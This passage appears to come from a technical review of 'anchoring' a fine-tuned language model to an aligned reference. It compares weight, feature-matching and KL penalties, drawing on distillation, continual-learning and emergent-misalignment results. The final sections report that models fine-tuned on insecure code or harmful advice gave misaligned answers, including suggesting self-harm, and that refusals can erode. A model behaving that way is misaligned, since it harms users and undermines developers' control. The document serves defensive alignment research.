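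Squared error or cosine on the original coordinates, with no projector, therefore seems the better default for an anchor. However, a few outsized coordinates in the residual stream can dominate both measures. Tsatsos found that, for this reason, cosines between raw directions within a single model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts used. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model made the comparison stable. An anchor could use the same correction, with the standard deviations taken once from the reference model and held fixed so that the scaling can't drift with the model.

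## What changes when the student starts as a copy of the reference?

A distilled student is usually smaller than its teacher and starts with weights that are random or copied from only some of the teacher's layers, so its matching loss usually starts high and falls as it learns. An anchored model starts as an exact copy of its reference, so its matching loss is zero before training and can only rise.

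In compression, the teacher already does what engineers want the student to do, so the student learns its task by matching the teacher. An anchored model starts as a copy of its reference, so matching can't teach it anything and the loss has to serve a different purpose. The model has to learn something the reference doesn't know, and a perfect match would mean that it had learned nothing. Even in compression, matching usually helps less when the student starts closer to its teacher, as Yu and colleagues found with copied weights.

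Starting from a copy also makes the mathematics simpler. We can work out what each kind of penalty does to small changes in the weights.

### Three penalties near the starting point

Let θ₀ be the list of all the reference model's weights, and θ₀ + d the same list for the model in training. The vector d records how far each weight has moved, and it is zero at the start. A penalty on the weights is the sum of the squared changes:

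weight penalty = dᵀd

Every weight counts equally here, whatever it does in the network.

For feature matching, let h be the activations at the matched layer, strung together into one long vector for all the tokens in the anchoring inputs. The Jacobian J is a matrix with one row for each activation and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that activation changes as that weight changes. If d is small, the activations change by approximately Jd, a step that *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) states as an explicit assumption. The squared error is then

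feature penalty = ‖h(θ₀ + d) − h(θ₀)‖² ≈ ‖Jd‖² = dᵀ(JᵀJ)d

Mean squared error divides this by the number of activations.

For the KL divergence, let p(y) be the reference model's probability for token y. *FAdam* (2024) expands the divergence in powers of d. The constant term is zero, because the two models start with equal probabilities. The linear term is −Σ p(y) ∇log p(y), where ∇ means the list of rates of change with respect to each weight. This equals −Σ ∇p(y), the rate of change of the total probability with its sign reversed. The total is always 1, so this term is zero too. What remains is

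KL penalty ≈ ½ dᵀFd, with F = Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) ∇log p(y)ᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix, averaged over the anchoring inputs. It appears here because it is also the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence, as *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) shows.

All three penalties have the form dᵀAd. They differ only in the matrix A, which determines how much each direction of change costs. The Fisher matrix is in fact a weighted version of JᵀJ. If J_z is the Jacobian of the logits, then

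F = J_zᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J_z

where diag(p) has the probabilities along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For small changes, KL matching is therefore feature matching on the logits, with very little weight on tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, discusses this connection under the name of the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix.

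### No resistance at the first step

The gradients of the three penalties are 2d, 2JᵀJd and Fd. Each is linear in d, so each is zero at the start, when d = 0. The first training step is therefore the same as it would be without the anchor, however large the anchor's weight λ, and the anchor affects training only after the model has moved.

Suppose that the task loss falls at a rate g as the weights move in some direction, and that moving a distance δ costs λaδ². The two balance at

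δ = g / (2λa)

Doubling λ halves the drift, but no finite λ removes it. If a is zero, the anchor doesn't limit the drift at all. Squared error, cosine loss and KL divergence are all flat at the start. An unsquared distance, with a penalty of λa|δ|, would have a slope from the beginning, so it would prevent any movement in that direction unless g were greater than λa.

Natural gradient methods also use the quadratic form of the KL divergence. *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (2013) uses it to choose steps that each change the model's predictions by a fixed amount. Those steps can add up to a large change, while an anchor always measures change from the original model.

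In their compression recipe, Muralidharan and colleagues set the weight on the internal loss to the output loss divided by the internal loss, and recalculate it during training. This fails when the student starts as an exact copy of the reference, because both losses are zero and the weight is undefined.

### Changes that cost nothing

A weight penalty penalizes changes equally in every direction. Feature matching leaves many directions free, and the largest group consists of the weights in the layers above the matched one. A 32-layer transformer computes layer 16 before layers 17 to 32, so changes to the later layers can't affect the hidden state at layer 16, and the columns of J for those layers contain only zeros. A penalty on layer 16 therefore doesn't restrict the upper half of the network or the output matrix. KL matching doesn't have this gap, because the output probabilities depend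 on every layer.

Changes below the matched layer can also go unpenalized if their effects on that layer cancel out. Suppose the matched hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the anchoring inputs contain 1,000 tokens. J then has about 4.1 million rows, so the penalty can resist movement in at most 4.1 million independent directions. A model with 8 billion weights can move in 8 billion independent directions, so at least 99.9% of them are unpenalized, to this order of approximation. This leaves the model room to learn, but also to change in ways the designers didn't intend.

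*Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) compares the two penalties on image models. L2SP penalises distance from the original model's weights, and LDIFS penalises distance from its features. The LDIFS models were farther from the original in their weights than the L2SP models, but closer to it in their features than any other fine-tuned model in the experiment.

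### A small shift that matters and a large one that doesn't

Squared error weights all directions in the hidden state equally, even though some affect the network's output more than others. Suppose a final hidden state has only two numbers, currently (0, 0), and the model multiplies the first by 20 to get a logit z. It then refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 0.50 at the start.

| Shift in the hidden state | Mean squared error | New probability of refusal | KL divergence |
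|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.005 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| (0, 10) | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The squared-error penalty is 10,000 times larger for the harmless shift than for the shift that changes the model's behaviour, so an anchor based on squared error would mostly prevent the harmless one.

Measured on the hidden state, the Fisher matrix correctly gives the first number a weight of 20² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100 and the second a weight of 0. For the small shift, the quadratic formula gives ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, close to the exact 0.43.

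In a middle layer, though, the large shift might not be harmless. Later layers might use the second number on other prompts, or start using it as training continues. Penalizing the shift would preserve information that doesn't affect the current answer, which only an internal penalty can do.

KL divergence has a different weakness, which is that it can stay small when a confident model loses much of its margin. At (0.5, 0), the logit is 10 and the model refuses with probability 0.99995. Moving the state to (0.2, 0) reduces the logit, and so the margin, by 60% to 4, but the probability only falls to 0.98 and the KL divergence is only 0.018. A move of the same size from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0) would give a KL divergence of 2.3, about 130 times as much. If the anchoring set contains only requests that the reference model refuses firmly, an output anchor may therefore allow the model's refusals to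 weaken considerably before the penalty becomes large, and the model might then answer a less typical request.

### Close hidden states and close outputs

If the final hidden states of two models are close enough, their outputs must be close too, provided the output matrix W stays fixed. Let Δh be the change in the final hidden state, taken after the model's last normalisation step. The logits change by Δz = WΔh. W can lengthen a vector by at most some factor, written ‖W‖, so the change in the logits is no longer than ‖W‖ times the change in the state. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that the squared distance between two models' logits is at least twice the KL divergence. Putting these together gives

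KL ≤ ½‖Δz‖² ≤ ½‖W‖² ‖Δh‖²

In the example, ‖W‖ is 20. For the shift of 0.1, the formula bounds the KL divergence at 2, and the true value is 0.43. The bound is useful only if the error in the hidden state is small compared with 1/‖W‖, and it no longer holds if training changes W.

If two models give the same probabilities on every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then a single invertible matrix converts one model's final hidden states into the other's. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the probabilities are only nearly equal, there may be no matrix that does this even approximately.

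Their proof constructs two models. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and a model gives the highest probability to the token whose vector lines up best with the hidden state. The second model has the first model's output vectors, shuffled among the tokens, and each hidden state moves with the vector of its most likely token, so both models make the same top prediction. But the neighbouring tokens are different, so no matrix converts one model's hidden states into the other's. Nielsen and colleagues then lengthen all the output vectors, which shrinks the probabilities of all the other tokens towards zero in both models. The KL divergence between the models shrinks with them.

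In a numerical version, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The hidden states remained unrelated throughout, with a mean canonical correlation of at most 0.001. This correlation is 1 when one set is a linear transformation of the other.

The same paper's experiment on trained image classifiers is weaker evidence. Two networks with almost equal test losses arranged their classes differently. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. The KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, which is not small, so the experiment shows only that equally good models can differ internally, a less surprising claim.

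In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues found a condition under which a small KL divergence does limit the distance between logits. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ, then

squared logit distance ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

This bound is little help for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 0.00001, which makes the factor in brackets about 53 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below 53,000.

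Nielsen and colleagues also tested whether this matters in practice, using synthetic pictures of birds. The teacher learned to recognise 33 classes of bird and 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The students learned only from the teacher's outputs for the classes. The researchers then trained linear classifiers to read the attributes from each student's final hidden state, where guessing would score about 3%.

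| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute error on logits | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared error on logits | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The KL student was slightly better than its teacher at naming birds, but it had lost nearly all the information about their attributes that a linear classifier could read. The students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the KL student, which was trained to minimise it. Some of the difference may therefore come from how easy each loss is to optimise, as well as from what it leaves unconstrained.

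These students didn't start as copies of the teacher. A copy begins with identical hidden states, and ordinary fine-tuning may never take it to a solution as distant as the one constructed in the proof. The 4-bit models that Tu and colleagues trained are a closer comparison, and output matching did make them less similar internally to their originals. Nielsen and colleagues haven't yet tested language models. Their theory covers only the final layer, and they describe the theory needed for earlier layers as an open problem.

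An anchor could use squared error on the logits instead of KL divergence, though with somewhat worse results. Muralidharan and colleagues compared the two while retraining an 8-billion-parameter language model with the ordinary next-word loss, and got a prediction loss of 2.117 with KL divergence and 2.144 with squared error. Nielsen and colleagues also warn that the teacher's scores for unlikely tokens may be partly noise, which the student would copy.

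A common way of saving memory is to store only the teacher's largest probabilities. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) stored the top 100 for each token. Because the teacher no longer had to run alongside the student, training ran 29% faster, with almost the same training loss. An anchor with a fixed set of prompts could do the same, but it would discard the small probabilities that, according to Nielsen and colleagues, contain much of the information about the model's internals.

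### Agreement on some inputs only

The guarantee above, like J and F, depends on the anchoring inputs. Suppose one weight affects the hidden state only when a request mentions chemistry. If no anchoring prompt mentions chemistry, the weight's column in J is zero, and so are its row and column in F. Training can then change that weight by any amount without increasing either penalty.

In practice, different inputs share most of a network's weights, so preserving features on some inputs helps preserve them on others. In the image experiment, *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* applied the feature penalty only to the satellite photographs used for fine-tuning, but the features also stayed close to the original on everyday photographs and traffic signs. The paper concludes that the fine-tuning data alone can be enough to preserve features.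 An anchor for refusals that used no harmful requests would rely on the same kind of spillover, and failure would have more serious consequences.

### Students pruned from their teachers

In compression, the students most like an anchored model are pruned ones, which engineers make by deleting parts of a trained model and retraining the rest. A pruned student keeps many of its teacher's weights, so the two begin with related coordinates, but its loss still starts above zero. When Muralidharan and colleagues pruned a 15-billion-parameter model to roughly half its size, its KL divergence from the original was between 5.1 and 8.4, depending on what they removed. A model with random weights started at 12.3. After a short retraining, the pruned models were at 0.37 to 0.49 and the random one was at 2.34.

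Muralidharan and colleagues advise omitting internal losses when a student keeps most of its layers, but they base this on nearly equal scores. With those losses, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 58.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and 26.8% on a programming test. With output matching alone, it scored 58.3% and 26.2%.

When Muralidharan and colleagues removed half the layers, internal losses reduced the prediction loss from 2.155 to 2.141 at best, and matching a poorly chosen layer raised it to 2.240. So even where they recommend internal losses, the benefit was small and depended on matching the right layer.

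Later projects, including *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, mostly followed this advice. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) used output matching alone, even for a version of Llama 3.1 8B cut from 32 layers to 16. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) did the same for models that combine attention with another kind of layer. These projects show that output matching works well enough for engineers to keep using it, but they add little evidence about what internal losses would have contributed.

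Ryskulov and colleagues compared hidden-state matching, output matching and both together, using a student of 3.2 billion parameters derived from Llama 3.1 8B. With hidden-state matching alone, the student scored about 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 4% on school mathematics problems. With output matching alone it scored 59.9% on MMLU and 65.9% on mathematics, and with both it scored 60.6% and 67.5%. We'd expect hidden-state matching alone to do this badly if the highest matched layer was below the output, because nothing would then have trained the layers above it to work with the student's new, narrower hidden states.

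The student that started closest to its teacher is from *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen et al., 2024), which reduced Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to 51 billion parameters by replacing many of its attention and feed-forward blocks with more efficient ones. Each new block first learned separately to reproduce the output of the block it replaced, with the original model's activations as its input. Once assembled, the student had a KL divergence of only 0.19 from the original model.

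They then trained the assembled model on about 5 billion tokens with different combinations of losses. The hidden-state loss was the cosine loss, summed over all layers. MT-Bench rates the quality of a model's conversation out of 10.

| Losses in use | MMLU | MT-Bench | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.39 | 8.67 | 0.19 |
| Hidden states | 79.40 | 8.74 | 0.16 |
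| Outputs | 79.33 | 8.68 | 0.10 |
| Hidden states and outputs | 79.61 | 8.87 | 0.11 |
| Next-word prediction | 78.55 | 7.71 | 0.31 |
| Next-word prediction and hidden states | 79.04 | 7.80 | 0.30 |
| Next-word prediction and outputs | 79.26 | 8.85 | 0.14 |
| All three | 79.45 | 8.66 | 0.14 |

Matching hidden states alone didn't cause a collapse here. It even brought the student's outputs slightly closer to the original's, presumably because this student began with working outputs and kept the original's width. Matching both hidden states and outputs gave the best scores, but it improved MMLU by only 0.28 points over matching outputs alone, and the KL divergence was no lower.

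The rows with next-word prediction are the most relevant to anchoring, because that loss pulled the model away from the original. On its own, it raised the KL divergence from 0.19 to 0.31 and made the model clearly worse at conversation. Adding the hidden-state loss barely helped on either measure, even though that loss covered every layer. Adding output matching instead of the hidden-state loss lowered the divergence to 0.14 and restored the conversation score.

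This is a warning against relying on an internal anchor alone, although the test has limits. The next-word loss came from general text, so the model wasn't learning a new skill. Bercovich and colleagues also added the losses without weighting them, and a larger weight on the hidden-state loss might have held the model closer to the reference.

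## Has matching features prevented forgetting when a network learns one task after another?

A neural network that trains on a second task often gets much worse at the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning, the field that tries to prevent it, has used distillation since 2016, with an earlier version of the network as the teacher. As in anchoring, the student starts as a copy of the teacher, and training on the new task then moves it away from the teacher.

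A network forgets an old task because the tasks share weights. Training on the new task changes those weights, and the new task's loss doesn't measure how much worse the network gets at the old one. The obvious remedy is joint training on the old and new data, but the old data may be private, lost or too large to keep using.

### Output matching on the new task's images

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, preserved an image classifier's old abilities with images from the new task alone. Their network has shared layers and a separate output layer for each task. They proceed in three steps:

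1. Run the original network on every new image and record the probabilities it gives for the old task's classes.
2. Add an output layer for the new task and train it while the rest of the network stays frozen.
3. Train the whole network on the new labels, with a second loss that keeps its old-task probabilities close to the recorded ones, at a temperature of 2.

If a network trained to recognise scenes is now learning to recognise birds, it has to keep giving each bird photograph the same scene probabilities as before. Those probabilities may be inaccurate, but keeping them steady limits how much the shared layers can change.

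In that example, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on scenes by 8.4 percentage points, Learning without Forgetting lowered it by 3.8, and joint training by 1.5. Learning without Forgetting did worst when the new images looked nothing like the old ones. When a network trained on ImageNet photographs then learned handwritten digits, its ImageNet accuracy fell by 7.3 points with Learning without Forgetting, 10.1 with fine-tuning, and 0.1 with joint training.

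Li and Hoiem also tested Less-Forgetting Learning, an early feature-matching method that discourages the shared features from changing and freezes the old output layer. It had no clear advantage over output matching. Across seven pairs of tasks, it did worse on the new task every time and better on the old task only twice.

### Pooled features in PODNet

In *PODNet*, Douillard, Cord and colleagues (2020) argued that matching features exactly leaves a network too little room to learn, so they matched summaries of the features instead. In their hardest test, an image classifier learned 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and then added the rest one at a time, keeping only 20 images of each old class. At every step, the teacher was a copy of the network from the step before.

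A convolutional layer outputs a(c, i, j), the activation of channel c at column i and row j. An exact match penalises every difference between the old and new activations. PODNet first squares the activations and adds them up along each row:

r(c, j) = Σᵢ a(c, i, j)²

It does the same for each column, scales each set of totals to length one, and penalises the squared distance between the old and new totals. Suppose one channel has a 2 × 2 grid with ones at the top left and bottom right and zeros elsewhere. If the ones move to the other two corners, every activation changes but every row and column total stays the same, so the move adds no penalty.

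The table gives accuracy averaged over all steps, for a classifier that assigns each image to the class whose average features are nearest to the image's own. PODNet can also match the features of the last layer directly, so the table has one column with this matching and one without it.

| Loss on intermediate layers | With last-layer matching | Without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 41.6 |
| Every activation | 49.7 | 42.2 |
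| Totals over channels | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| Totals over the whole image | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| Totals over rows and columns | 61.4 | 61.4 |

When the last layer was matched too, exact matching did worse than using no intermediate loss, while matching row and column totals did 8 points better. Douillard and colleagues tuned each loss, but they probably didn't try very small weights, since a weight close to zero should have done no harm. With the network's ordinary output layer as the classifier, exact matching was only 0.6 points worse than using no intermediate loss.

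Once PODNet matched the row and column totals, also matching the last layer made no difference. This is the opposite of the usual advice in compression, where matching the last layer alone often works best. PODNet's advantage over earlier methods grew with the number of steps, from 0.8 points when the network learned ten classes at a time to 12.1 points when it learned one at a time.

PODNet is good evidence for a looser match, but the totals of squared activations it compares would work badly for an anchor because squaring removes each activation's sign. If a coordinate in a language model were positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones, training could swap the signs without changing those totals.

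### Predicting the old features from the new ones

CaSSLe lets the features change more freely, as long as a small network can still predict the old features from the new ones. Fini, Turrisi da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Models are Continual Learners*, designed it for image encoders trained without labels to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture, such as a crop and a recoloured copy.

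Let z_A and z_B be the encoder's features for the two versions, and z̄_A the features that a frozen copy from the previous task gives the first version. CaSSLe adds a predictor g, a two-layer network that trains alongside the encoder. The total loss is

L(z_A, z_B) + L(g(z_A), z̄_A)

where L is whichever loss the encoder already used. If g can reconstruct the old features perfectly, the new ones must contain at least as much information. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) adds that the predictor also helps prevent collapse, in which an encoder gives every picture the same features.

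Fini and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into five groups of classes and trained an encoder on one group after another, using methods such as SimCLR, Barlow Twins and BYOL. After the last group, they trained a linear classifier on the encoder's features.

| Method | SimCLR | Barlow Twins | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.9 | 54.3 | 52.7 |
| Weight penalty | 53.6 | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| PODNet's loss | 51.3 | 55.9 | 57.9 |
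| CaSSLe without the predictor | 52.6 | 57.3 | 58.6 |
| CaSSLe | 58.3 | 60.4 | 62.2 |

The predictor added 3 to 6 points on CIFAR-100, but not by preventing forgetting. Even ordinary fine-tuning forgot at most 1 point there, so CaSSLe's advantage must have come mainly from learning better features. CaSSLe did reduce forgetting on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, from 10.7 points to 1.3 with Barlow Twins and from 8.1 to 2.2 with SimCLR. The predictor ablation does not cover that dataset.

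The survey *Lifelong Representations* (2026) describes direct feature matching as too rigid and predictors like CaSSLe's as the remedy. This remedy makes sense when engineers will train a new classifier on the features anyway. In an anchor, though, a predictor would have the same weakness as the mutual-information loss, because the features can retain the old information without the model using it.

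### LDIFS

The feature-matching study closest to anchoring is *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, by Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues. It starts from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The study measures how much of CLIP's broad knowledge remains after its image encoder is fine-tuned on one narrow dataset.

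Their method, LDIFS, which other researchers have since applied to language-model safety, records the encoder's activations at five depths. In the main experiments, each depth has 50 tokens of 768 numbers, or 38,400 numbers in all. LDIFS scales each of these five vectors to length one and joins them into a single vector Φ(x) for the image x. With θ₀ for the original weights and θ for the current ones, the loss is

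cross-entropy on the new task + λ · average of ‖Φ_θ(x) − Φ_θ₀(x)‖²

The average covers only the fine-tuning images, and λ was 10. The loss uses no predictor or pooling, so unlike PODNet's loss, it changes when a feature changes sign.

Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on ten datasets, including satellite photographs, traffic signs and house numbers. To measure forgetting, they trained a linear classifier on the encoder's features for a different dataset, before and after fine-tuning, and compared the two accuracies. The results are averages over the ten datasets, from runs that trained the new output layer before the rest of the network.

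| Training | Accuracy on the new dataset | Change on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.6 | −2.6 |
| Weight penalty | 90.7 | +0.3 |
| LDIFS | 91.7 | +0.9 |

LDIFS prevented forgetting on average, without reducing performance on the new task. Training on the house-number dataset caused the most forgetting, lowering accuracy on other tasks by 8.7 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.1 with the weight penalty and 0.3 with LDIFS.

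The simple weight penalty also prevented most of the forgetting. Its main drawback was that the model scored about a point lower on the new task. LDIFS had a larger lead when the output layer was built from CLIP's vectors for the class names instead of being trained. In that setting, the average change on other datasets was −1.6 points with the weight penalty and +0.5 with LDIFS.

Testing with a newly trained classifier can hide much of the damage from fine-tuning. CLIP can also classify pictures without one, by comparing each picture's vector with its text encoder's vectors for the class names. After ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, accuracy at identifying car models fell by 8.3 points with a newly trained classifier and by 36.9 points with the text encoder. The pictures' vectors still held most of the information, but they no longer matched the text encoder's vectors as well. With LDIFS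 the two losses were 1.3 and 4.0 points, and with the weight penalty they were 0.6 and 4.2.

This is some of the best evidence for anchoring features in their original coordinates, because a language model's later layers rely on those coordinates much as CLIP's text encoder does. A test that trains a new probe on the anchored model could miss the same kind of damage.

LDIFS also did well when CLIP learned three datasets in succession, first house numbers, then CIFAR-10, then aerial photographs. The table shows the accuracy of linear classifiers after the last dataset.

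| Training | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Aerial photographs | Six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.0 | 96.3 | 94.3 | 82.1 |
| Weight penalty | 91.9 | 97.3 | 93.4 | 86.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 90.5 | 93.9 | 94.2 | 80.7 |
| LDIFS | 96.7 | 97.4 | 95.0 | 87.1 |
| Joint training | 97.0 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 80.1 |

LDIFS nearly matched joint training on the three datasets in the sequence, without using the old images. On the six other datasets, it was 7 points better than joint training. Joint training protected only the tasks whose data it included, while LDIFS also protected knowledge that nobody had listed in advance. An anchor needs this breadth because its designers can't write a test for every value they want to keep.

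Learning without Forgetting did no better than ordinary fine-tuning in this experiment. Aerial photographs may be too different from house numbers for matching outputs on one to preserve the outputs needed for the other, as with Li and Hoiem's digits.

When Mukhoti and colleagues matched only the last layer instead of several depths, the earlier features drifted and the model forgot considerably more. They warn that LDIFS may preserve the original model's biases along with its knowledge. Anchoring a language model to an aligned reference could likewise preserve any flaw in the reference that the alignment tests had missed.

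### The first model or the latest one

Learning without Forgetting, PODNet and CaSSLe all replace the reference model after each task. The first model can't do the later tasks, so training a network only to resemble it would not directly preserve what the network learned from those tasks.

However, small changes can accumulate when the reference is replaced after every task. Suppose ten successive tasks pull the model equally hard in the same direction, and the penalty balances each pull at a drift of δ. The total drift stays at δ if the reference is always the first model, but reaches 10δ if the reference is replaced after every task, even though the penalty never measures a drift of more than δ. Li and Hoiem, who recorded new target probabilities before each task, found that their method fell behind joint training on the original task as more tasks were added.

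*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) provides the main comparison of references in language models. Its method uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question and an expert's worked answer, while the student receives only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. This lets the student learn from the expert's answer without copying it word for word.

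They tried three versions of the teacher's weights:

- With the original weights, training was stable but the results were worse, because the teacher didn't benefit from what the student had learned.
- With the student's current weights, small random changes reinforced each other and training became unstable.
- With a moving average of the student's weights, training was stable and the results were best.

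A moving-average teacher works well for learning new skills, but it would be a risky anchor. The teacher has to supply the new skill as well as restrain the student, so it helps if the teacher improves, whereas an aligned reference only has to restrain the model. If the reference followed the model, it would gradually absorb the drift it was meant to prevent, and nobody would have tested the updated reference for alignment.

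A model can retain later tasks even when its reference stays fixed. In *GeRe*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on a series of tasks while matching stored activations from the original model on a fixed set of general texts. They report that this preserved both general abilities and the tasks learned along the way, without replaying examples from those tasks. For alignment, the first approved model therefore seems the better reference, and a company could replace it after a new round of alignment tests.

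### Inputs for the penalty when the old data are gone

The easiest option is to compute the penalty on the new task's own inputs, as Learning without Forgetting and LDIFS do. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that these inputs may represent the old tasks poorly, and that the method works best when the old and new tasks are similar. LDIFS still protected performance on unrelated datasets, perhaps because it matched many more feature values per image, taken from several layers. But results on photographs can't show that a penalty computed on harmless text would protect a language model's refusals.

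A second option is to store some old examples. PODNet's average accuracy was 48.4% with 5 stored images per class, 61.4% with 20 and 63.6% with 200, so most of the gain came between 5 and 20. Storing more examples also reduced the need to match features. With the ordinary output layer and 20 images per class, PODNet scored 58.0%, against 47.1% for BiC, which matches outputs. With 200 images per class, the scores were 67.6% and 67.5%.

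Replaying stored examples can also fail. In Fini and colleagues' tests, replaying stored images barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute this to overfitting, since their encoders trained for hundreds of passes and saw the same few images repeatedly. Layer matching also overfit when it was used to compress models with small datasets.

*GeRe* uses a third source, about 1,000 texts typical of pre-training data. It reserves part of every training batch for them, so that every update includes the penalty. It also matches features less strictly. For each coordinate of the last hidden state, Zhang and colleagues compute the original model's mean and standard deviation over these texts, then divide the values into three bands: more than one standard deviation below the mean, within one standard deviation of it, and more than one above. The penalty applies only when a value leaves its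 original band. A coordinate can move from 0.9 standard deviations below the mean to 0.9 above it without penalty, but moving from 0.9 to 1.5 above is penalized.

They report that this loss consistently beat exact feature matching, KL divergence and ordinary training on the same texts. The result agrees with PODNet's finding that a looser match can work better. For an anchor, though, a penalty-free range of two standard deviations may be too wide if a modest shift can change a refusal.

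The fourth source is the model's own output. Shenfeld and colleagues compute their loss on responses the student has just written, so the loss covers the situations the student gets into. When they trained the student on a fixed set of the teacher's responses instead, it learned the new task less well.

Alignment developers are in a better position than most continual-learning researchers because they still have the approved model and can write new harmful and harmless prompts and record its activations on them. The difficulty is covering enough kinds of requests.

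### How far the vision results carry over

The methods with the strongest results for teaching language models tasks in sequence match outputs rather than features. Shenfeld and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three skills in turn: answering chemistry questions, calling software tools and clinical reasoning. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill deteriorated once training moved on to the next, but with self-distillation the model kept all three and most of its performance on six general benchmarks.

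One reason may be that matching the teacher requires a smaller change to the model. On the tool-use task, the teacher solved every example when shown a worked answer, while the base model solved 42%. Yet the teacher's KL divergence from the base model was only 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples.

The method takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It did worse with a 3-billion-parameter model, because small models learn less from an example in the prompt. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) discusses failures of related methods in reasoning models. The six general benchmarks include a test of truthfulness but no test of refusals.

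Some large models forget little even without a distillation loss. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on one task after another, where each model controlled a robot from camera images and written instructions. The models forgot little when they were large and pre-trained, learned from their own attempts, and were trained by changing only a small set of added weights. Removing any one of these conditions brought catastrophic forgetting back. Larger models also forgot less in the LDIFS study. The PODNet and CaSSLe experiments used small networks, so their results probably overstate how much help a large language model needs to retain its general skills. Refusals may be more fragile than those skills, since they can weaken sharply after fine-tuning on harmless data.

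Language models can also forget through changes to the output matrix, which hidden-state matching doesn't constrain. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting in its experiments to this matrix's vectors for tokens that never appear in the new training data. A one-line change to the optimiser removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven stable configurations, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. Repairing the vectors after training recovered less than 5%.

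The problem is worst when the new data use a narrow vocabulary, as when a multilingual model trains on a single language. Freezing the output matrix would prevent it, and matching outputs on text that contains the tokens missing from the new data might too.

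## Does matching internals keep fine-tuned language models aligned?

Training a language model on narrow harmful data can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training models to answer programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

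Emergent misalignment is a demanding test for an anchor because the damage appears on subjects that the training data don't cover. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) used this test to compare an internal anchor with an output anchor under the same conditions.

### A direct comparison

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples from one of four datasets. One contains the flawed code, and the other three contain subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's own weights and trains small matrices added to them.

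Both anchors were penalties that compared the fine-tuned model with its original version on the harmful training examples themselves. The output anchor was a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1. The internal anchor was LDIFS, a feature-matching loss first used on image models, with a weight of 1. It penalised the squared distance between the two models' hidden states at every fifth layer and every token.

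Afterwards the models answered eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, each asked in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The original model gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time.

| Training data | No defence | LDIFS | KL penalty |
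|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 25.29% | 26.75% | 2.21% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 20.21% | 1.58% |
| Security | 26.25% | 24.42% | 2.04% |
| Code | 4.01% | 3.64% | 0.38% |

With LDIFS, an average of 18.8% of answers across the four datasets were misaligned, the same as with no defence. The KL penalty cut the average to 1.6%.

Each score comes from a single run. A second KL result for the legal data, at the same weight, is 2.96% instead of 2.21%, so differences of about a point mean little. The gap between KL and LDIFS is at least 18 points on the three advice datasets, far too large to be noise of that kind. KL also worked on the larger Qwen2.5-32B, cutting misalignment after legal training from 40.8% to 5.8%. Kaczér and colleagues did not report LDIFS results for that model.

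### Too weak, or aimed at the wrong thing?

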